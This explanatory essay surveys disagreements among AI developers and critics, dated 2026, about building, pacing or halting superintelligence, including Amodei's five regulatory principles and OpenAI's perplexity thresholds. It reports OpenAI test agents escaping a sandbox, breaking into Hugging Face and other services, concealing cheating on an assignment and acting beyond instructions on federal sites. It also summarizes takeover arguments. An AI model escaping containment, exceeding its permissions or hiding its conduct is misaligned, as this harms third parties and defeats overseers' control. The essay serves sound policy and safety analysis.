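# Rival views among AI developers on how to reach superintelligence, and what their disagreement means for a safe transition

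## Who disagrees, and about what

Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. It remains theoretical, but a growing number of organisations are openly trying to build it. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, lists companies devoted solely to this goal alongside established firms such as Meta and Alibaba. People at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, disagree about whether superintelligence should exist, how fast it should arrive, who should control it and what a good result would be.

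Two technical ideas recur throughout the dispute. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training their more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Recursive self-improvement makes alignment more urgent. While people do the research, the speed of human work limits progress. Amadori and colleagues explain that once AI systems do the research, a developer with slightly better systems can use them to make even better ones, and its lead may grow at an accelerating rate. An alignment mistake could also pass from one generation of systems to the next before anyone noticed.

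The transition is the period between today's AI systems and a settled order in a world with superintelligence. How safely it goes depends partly on engineering and partly on how rival factions behave towards each other. A faction is a group of people who share a view of the right path to superintelligence and act on it. Factions often cut across companies.

### Four kinds of disagreement

People who argue about superintelligence may be arguing about facts, strategy, goals or who should have authority, and evidence that would settle one of these disputes might not resolve the others.

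The factual dispute is mostly over how likely disaster is. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, that current models pose no such threat and that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 0% (Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner) to more than 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject). These estimates do not all cover the same event. The 10–25% they give for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes deliberate misuse as well as loss of control.

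Amadori and colleagues describe three views of where AI is heading. Some people expect whoever first builds superintelligence to dominate the world, while others expect it to escape control and destroy or permanently subjugate humanity. Both groups expect rapid progress and enormously powerful AI, but they disagree about whether anyone will learn to control it in time. A third group doubts that AI will become that powerful, and expects it to take over much human work while leaving states and the economy recognisable. The authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture, so they have a side in the dispute they classify.

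Developers disagree about whether to build, slow down or stop in response to the risk. On 30 November 2026 Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported. He argued that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that he thinks AI can be developed safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he came to think otherwise. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about strategy. Hubinger said publicly that Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the risk of extinction, was right about that risk, but Hubinger stayed at the company.

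Disagreements about goals are harder to settle with evidence, because they concern which results are worth having. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, said in the autumn debate that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and remains under human control, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*. Some people in the field reject the requirement of human control and think AI might rightly take charge one day. They and Nadella could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether humans should stay in control.

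Authority is the question of who gets to decide. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in February 2025 that the people leading the technology carried "probably too much" responsibility, and that society needed to think about what bodies should govern it. Pillay, in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, pairs this with Amodei's remark that his decisions feel balanced on a knife's edge, since building too fast risks losing control and building too slowly risks an authoritarian victory. The fear of an authoritarian victory is about authority, but it also gives developers a reason to hurry, even if they believe hurrying is dangerous. Some version of that reasoning led to the founding of most of the leading American developers.

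### How distrust produced new developers

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their stated aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems. They had no serious rival to distrust, but in 2011 Legg told readers of the forum LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Google bought the company in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused. This fits the critics' complaint that a commercial owner makes the final decisions, whatever the founders intended.

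OpenAI's founders started it because Google owned DeepMind. In 2015, as Pillay recalls, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wanted to build it anyway. In an email to Elon Musk that May, which Musk's lawsuit later made public, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December he, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI as a non-profit with no need to earn a financial return.

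The founders soon began to suspect one another of the same thing. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an AI dictatorship, and that the structure Musk wanted could give him sole control. Musk left the board in early 2018. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable mission for private gain. OpenAI responded by publishing correspondence in which Musk himself had sought control of a for-profit company.

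Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has denied that they left over commercialisation or the Microsoft deal. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision from inside, and better to take people you trust and carry out your own. The thinking behind that vision, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), is that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. On this view, the world is safer with a careful developer at the frontier than without one. Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company pushes competitors to copy it.

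Critics point out how well this theory suits Anthropic's business. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants for argument's sake that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a $30 trillion market. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes an objection that does not depend on bad faith. He argues that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, so it spurs its rivals on in both races. He thinks Anthropic's best practice is still far from adequate, which would make this a poor trade-off.

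In April 2023, Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its models to be untruthful. He proposed to build a system that sought the truth above all, and guessed that an AI curious about the universe would find humans too interesting to destroy. He announced xAI that July. His timing drew suspicion because he had incorporated the company in March, the same month he signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. OpenAI has since alleged in court that his litigation serves a competitor.

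Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and then regretted it. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their launch statement promised a single product, safe superintelligence, and a business model that would insulate safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors reportedly valued the company at $32 billion within a year, before it had a product. The founders can put off commercial pressure, but those investors presumably expect a return.

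Sincere fear and commercial ambition are difficult to tell apart here, because either would lead a founder to start a company, raise large sums and train larger models. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Pillay that public idealism often differs from the business logic behind decisions, and that AI teams have repeatedly had to skip steps to launch before a competitor. Her account is evidence of how competition affects companies' conduct, but it doesn't establish what the founders believed, since sincere and cynical founders face the same pressure to launch first.

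### July to September 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 turned these old suspicions into an argument about what to do immediately. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers on their own) got out of a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that the agents ran code in 41 places on the company's live data systems, copied four private code repositories and coordinated without human direction. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

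OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on 21 July. It stressed that the models were running with reduced safeguards, unlike its public products, and that no OpenAI customer data was affected. The delay may matter more than the damage, because OpenAI first noticed signs of the intrusion six days after it had ended.

OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The reasons were the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI labels Critical. OpenAI confirmed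 that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said that it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. It said the frontier companies had settled on the milder word "pacing", which means continuing to develop AI but limiting capability gains to a speed that safety work can match. Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. But by September both companies had disclosed cases of their models breaking out of tests or entering real computer systems without permission, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

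Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought many at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic understood it well and raced anyway, convinced that nobody else would behave responsibly.

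Coxon's testimony is better evidence of what people at Anthropic believe than of how the company behaves. Hubinger, who had good reason to play the matter down, confirmed that the fear was real. Coxon also left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had no obvious financial motive for talking up the company. But he had worked there for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried that competitive pressure would make it do so later.

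Within days Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk backed him. OpenAI then paused again. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), carried by the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI made the decision hours after a disclosure on 25 September that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. The agents obtained no non-public information. OpenAI later linked the pause to a different event, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet in September. Its statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, said training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. By that account, the pause began around 20 September, and the public probably learned of it on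 the 25th.

OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses it found in the meantime. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year and said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Where people stood in autumn 2026

By the autumn there were three main positions on strategy, but some people did not fit neatly into one. Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, founded a frontier developer that year and endorsed pacing in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, declined to support a coordinated slowdown, although he had delayed his company's Muse release from April to September over safety. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, supported the companies' plans to slow down but opposed any regulation requiring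 it. Employees may also disagree with their employers, as Coxon and Hubinger did in opposite ways. The positions attributed to people below are based on what they said that autumn about the next step, which is a poor guide to what they think about ends or authority.

| Position | What its holders ask for | Who held it in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build, but slow down | Continued development at a pace safety work can match, with outside checks | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Elon Musk (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) |
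| Stop | A legal ban on superintelligence, or a temporary halt to capability gains | Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders (ban); Jacob Coxon (suggested a temporary halt) |
| Keep building | No coordinated slowdown; safety left largely to companies and their incentives | Donald Trump, Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) |

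## Build, but slow down

People who want to build superintelligence slowly usually begin by arguing that others would build it even if they didn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He says he feels the urgency personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

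In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that developers can affect the size of the risk through the safeguards they use, how carefully they train a model, how closely they look inside it and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He also expects well-built systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. How much a careful company lowers the total risk depends heavily on its influence over competitors, because a safe model at Anthropic doesn't make a reckless developer's model safe.

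Amodei uses hiring to explain how this influence, the "race to the top", works. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can apply similar pressure. Mowshowitz (thezvi) likes this mechanism but thinks it could mislead rivals about how much recruits care about a practice, since a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may name one because it sounds right.

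There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic. In September the company committed to hosting embedded evaluators, independent outsiders with employee-like access who check its safety practices. Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an article hostile to the whole plan. But hosting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so this doesn't show that rivals would copy a larger one.

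### Why slow down now

Amodei thought proposals to pause AI made little sense in 2023, because he could not see what developers would do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment.

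Two developments in the summer of 2026 changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to speed up the work of building its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack is evidence that agents can behave this way, but it is weaker evidence of when they could do so on that scale.

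METR, an outside evaluator, has found evidence of the acceleration. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it later examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic kept much of the evidence private for commercial reasons.

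As Amodei uses the word, pacing also requires outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time over safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. That definition is easier to check, because nobody has to judge how much time is enough.

His September plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits, with their governments' support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not insist on that order. In November he turned to the laws that could make American companies take part.

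### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei had been moving towards stronger regulation for some months. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an essay and legislative framework from June 2026, in which he said transparency rules were no longer enough and a government agency should be able to block dangerous models. The November principles would give government more control over what happens inside companies before release.

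Under his first principle, companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model, start using one internally, or release one. The assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents publicly but could share sensitive material only with regulators or evaluators. The early timing matters because the Hugging Face attack involved models that OpenAI was still testing, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Mowshowitz supports the requirement but thinks a company could easily game it. He notes that Anthropic itself has written one safety framework to comply with California's law and another that it treats as the real one.

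Under the second principle, government agencies or outside organisations they license would test the models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a critical account, lists the subjects of the tests as biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. Testers would also try to steal a company's model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and other secrets, to see how well it protects them. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block release, training or internal use through a defined legal process. Mowshowitz points out that the major companies already test their models before release, so the value of the law would depend on what happens when a model fails.

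The third principle would require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators could work for the government or for government-licensed private organisations.

The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei accepts that developers use AI to help with research, but he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor without human involvement. He says current models cannot do this but may soon be able to. His proposed law would impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait, and the law would probably include narrow exceptions for safety and security work.

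Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. Suppose AI systems became so good at research that designing and training a successor took no time. If each new model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be about four generations in a year. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and a 14-day wait about 26. Human researchers could study the latest model during each wait. Older models could keep helping with research in the meantime, so the rule would slow the cycle without stopping it. Regulators would have to decide which models count as significantly more capable, and stop companies from passing off ordinary research as safety work.

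Under the fifth principle, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security standards that go with them, then block the training or use of any model that passed a threshold without meeting the standards. It could act even if a model posed no immediate danger. Amodei suggests CAISSI, the AI safety body within the US standards institute NIST, as one agency that could do this. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no thresholds. The agency would have to decide the hardest question, how much safety is enough for a given level of capability.

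Amodei wants all of this to apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Federal law would set a minimum, so states could go further in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. He also wants controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres.

### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic also announced several measures of its own. Diario TI says Amodei presented them as experiments, not permanent commitments. The largest was a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by January.

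Anthropic is also trying a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research, though it can use it for safety and alignment work. This keeps Anthropic from immediately using a new model to develop its successor. Amodei admits that the delay is much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require, and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

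According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic had moved dozens of people from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 more. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also held back the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Smaller research projects on future models continued throughout.

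### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay appeared. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that AI should give people more power over their own lives. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

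They propose two principles for standards that developers would share. The standards should limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, and should require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. In a post on X that day, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

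Altman and Brockman want these limits even if researchers solve alignment. They reason that humans might be unable to control a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Amodei's five principles, by contrast, are mainly meant to give safety work time to keep up with capability. If he were satisfied that a far more capable system was safe, the principles would not obviously stop a company from building it.

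#### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's preferred measure for the thresholds is perplexity, used together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. To score the model, researchers show it text that it did not see in training and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next:

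log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this score. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the scores OpenAI published for text from its internal codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been setting its models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model that solved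 the problems, and Pachocki expects the further abilities at around 2.0. Small differences in the score can therefore matter a lot, so regulators or companies would need to measure it precisely.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he proposed no figure or date for the limit.

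He concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* sets out. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and near that point a small improvement could bring a large gain in intelligence. Perplexity also misses improvements made after pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. This last weakness seems the most serious for a safety limit.

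Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the pretraining stage. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed most of that progress and encouraged companies to pursue gains it could not detect.

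Mowshowitz still finds perplexity useful. He quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers it a much better guide than computing power because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing. But he also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity scores. That makes it hard to set a limit in advance that would keep models from reaching a dangerous ability.

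### Law, measurement and enforcement

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What they would limit | The speed of self-improvement, and capability that outruns safety | How far superintelligence exceeds people |
| Law | A federal law for frontier companies, with states free to go further in most areas | Standards shared by developers; the post names no law or regulator |
| Measurement | Capability thresholds chosen by an agency; no figures yet | Perplexity and other tests; no figures yet |
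| Enforcement | Power to block models, evaluators inside companies, legal liability | Developers' commitments; the post names no inspector or penalty |

Amodei has a clearer answer to companies that refuse to cooperate. He argues that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that broke the rules could endanger the public, and that compliance should be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Altman and Brockman recognise the same problem. They complain that OpenAI has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and say shared standards would keep careful companies from losing out. But a company would still have a reason to break a voluntary standard if it expected to gain by doing so.

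Rivals who agree on voluntary standards that limit what they develop could also be breaking competition law. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity as part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement that leading companies signed in September. Doing so could at least involve the government.

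OpenAI published its scores and proposed a common scale, while Amodei left the choice of thresholds to an agency. The plans are compatible on this point, because an agency with the powers Amodei wants could use OpenAI's scale along with tests that cover reasoning. Diario TI reports that he welcomed perplexity as a step towards a shared measure of capability.

### Does slowing down protect the leading companies?

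David Sacks told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. In a 13 September post, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he said their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He accused them of wanting to form a cartel and have evaluators police competitors who were not even at the frontier. If they would slow down only in exchange for their preferred regulations, he said, he would see that as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them.

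The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, also called the proposals self-serving. According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he argues that a general slowdown would protect the leading American companies from Chinese and open-source developers, who are catching up. He also argues that warnings about dangerous AI advertise how powerful a company's products are, which could appeal to investors.

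Regulation has protected established companies before. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. Audits may similarly protect large AI companies, which can absorb the fixed costs more easily than small ones. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but critics have reason to ask for evaluators with fewer ties to the companies they evaluate.

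Amodei was already working on AI risk in 2016 and asked the Senate for testing and audits in 2023, so he did not invent the danger to sell shares in 2026. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* says Anthropic's leaders seem sincere. But sincere people can still propose rules that benefit their own company, so the details of the rules matter more than the motives.

As written, Anthropic's June framework would spare small companies. It covered developers that used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (calculations) in training and also had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. A critic quoted by Hot Air objects that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use. Because that threshold is low, the fairness of the rules may depend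 on whether the final law keeps the revenue and spending tests.

Capability thresholds could even work against the company with the most capable model, which would reach a threshold first and might have to wait while its rivals caught up. It would regain its advantage if it had helped write the safety standards and could meet them first. This is partly why the choice of regulator matters so much. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it.

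Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with Amodei's essay. Diario TI, again relaying TechCrunch, describes an Anthropic draft bill, reported in October, that would have overridden state laws. A month later Amodei wrote that states should generally be free to go further than federal law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the company lobbies for minimal oversight regardless of what it writes in its essays. Amodei may have changed his mind in between, but the text of the next bill Anthropic supports will be better evidence of the company's position than either essay.

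#### What the slowdown cost

The delay to pretraining partly answers Sacks and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, since Anthropic acted before Congress had given it anything in return. Before the autumn, critics could say that the company had given up nothing. When it suggested in June that the world should have the option of a temporary slowdown, Marcus called the idea "cost-free" rhetoric, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

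Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also gave up some product releases and moved many researchers off capabilities work. One sceptic on X, quoted by Hot Air, suggested that the company had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. Outsiders cannot rule this out, although it would not explain why Anthropic moved the researchers.

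Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. This weakens the idea that the delay was a great financial sacrifice, but one day's trading is poor evidence for a company that had listed only 11 days earlier and whose shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. Most of the commercial damage from a six-week delay would also come later, if a rival released a better model first.

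OpenAI says that its pause in September came at "a real competitive cost", though its post gives no figure. Publishing its perplexity scores also put it at a disadvantage, because they showed competitors how its pretraining was progressing. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, accepts that this disadvantage was real. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it could deal with safety questions more easily as a private company. Burry suspected that this too would add to the impression of extraordinarily powerful technology. Safety or marketing could explain the postponed share sale, but the lost training time and published secrets are harder to explain as marketing.

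### Does a careful leader speed up the race?

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic spurs its rivals on by racing to lead them, an objection that would apply even if both companies had made large sacrifices. Amodei acknowledges a real tension here. He says the race to the top works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz argues from that admission that if Anthropic could influence its rivals from second place, it has less need to push the frontier forward.

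Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. But nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. OpenAI's quick promise on embedded evaluators suggests that Anthropic's example can improve practice elsewhere. That benefit has to be weighed against the acceleration of Anthropic's own progress, which METR estimated had roughly doubled in speed.

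Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but he also thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right about both, American companies would lose their lead by spending that long on safety, unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back. Even a six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead. The plan therefore relies on international measures that Amodei considers difficult, and without them his reason for slowing down conflicts with his reason for building at all.

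Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant country and company. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states would not count against such a pause, so to oppose it he would have to rely on the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. He has promised to stop if he loses that belief, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei holds it or how he would realise in time that he was wrong.

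## Stop until it can be shown to be safe

Supporters of a moratorium want developers to stop, by agreement or by law, until somebody has good grounds for believing that superintelligence would be safe, whereas Amodei would keep building until he had reason to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case for a moratorium in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that spent some two decades on alignment research, concluded that the field would not solve the problem in time, and turned to campaigning for a halt.

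### Why good intentions are not enough

The book's argument starts with how developers make AI. Engineers write the training program, but nobody writes the billions of numbers it produces, and nobody can reliably read a model's aims from them. Because training rewards behaviour, a system that behaves well in training may have the aims its developers intended, or different aims that led to the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste without supplying energy. A superintelligence could find equally unexpected ways to satisfy whatever aims it ended up with.

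A superintelligence could kill people without hating them. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, which people also use, and without people who might switch the system off or build a rival to it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win a conflict with people, but they expect it to win, just as a beginner at chess can expect to lose to a grandmaster without being able to predict the moves.

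They also think developers get only one chance. While a system is too weak to take over, engineers can study and correct its failures. But its safety depends on how it behaves once it could take over, and nobody can test that without risking a takeover. Space probe engineers have a milder version of this problem, since some faults appear only in flight, when nobody can reach the probe to repair it.

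The "anyone" in the book's title follows from these steps. If no known method works, even a careful developer lacks a working one, and its good intentions are no reason to let it proceed. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore reject the reasoning that led Altman and later Amodei to try to build the technology before someone worse did.

The Hugging Face attack supports the first part of the argument. The agents broke into the company to find answers to an assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. So they understood what people wanted and did something else. The attack is much weaker evidence that there is only one chance, because OpenAI regained control and could learn from it.

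Many researchers who share the fear disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about that last step. They hope developers can stop at a level of capability high enough to help with alignment research but too low for a takeover. This is more plausible if capability grows gradually than if self-improvement causes a sudden, runaway increase. But a developer would have to recognise the dangerous level before reaching it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued on 30 November that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose in future, Common Dreams reported. They were criticising Amodei's plan to regulate models case by case, but their argument also applies to a developer who plans to stop just short of the dangerous level.

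The case for stopping doesn't depend on the near-certainty in the book's title. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could agree with him and still expect things to turn out well.

### Three demands that people run together

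Campaigners who say "stop" may mean that nobody should ever build superintelligence, that nobody should build it until certain conditions are met, or that developers should pause their current work. These demands have different consequences for a company training a model today.

| Demand | What would stop | When it could resume | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build it | Work on superintelligence | Never | The permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill |
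| Not until it is safe | Work on superintelligence | When the stated conditions are met | The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence |
| Pause now | Training of the most capable models | After a fixed time, new rules or a later decision | The bill's temporary pause; David Krueger's moratorium |

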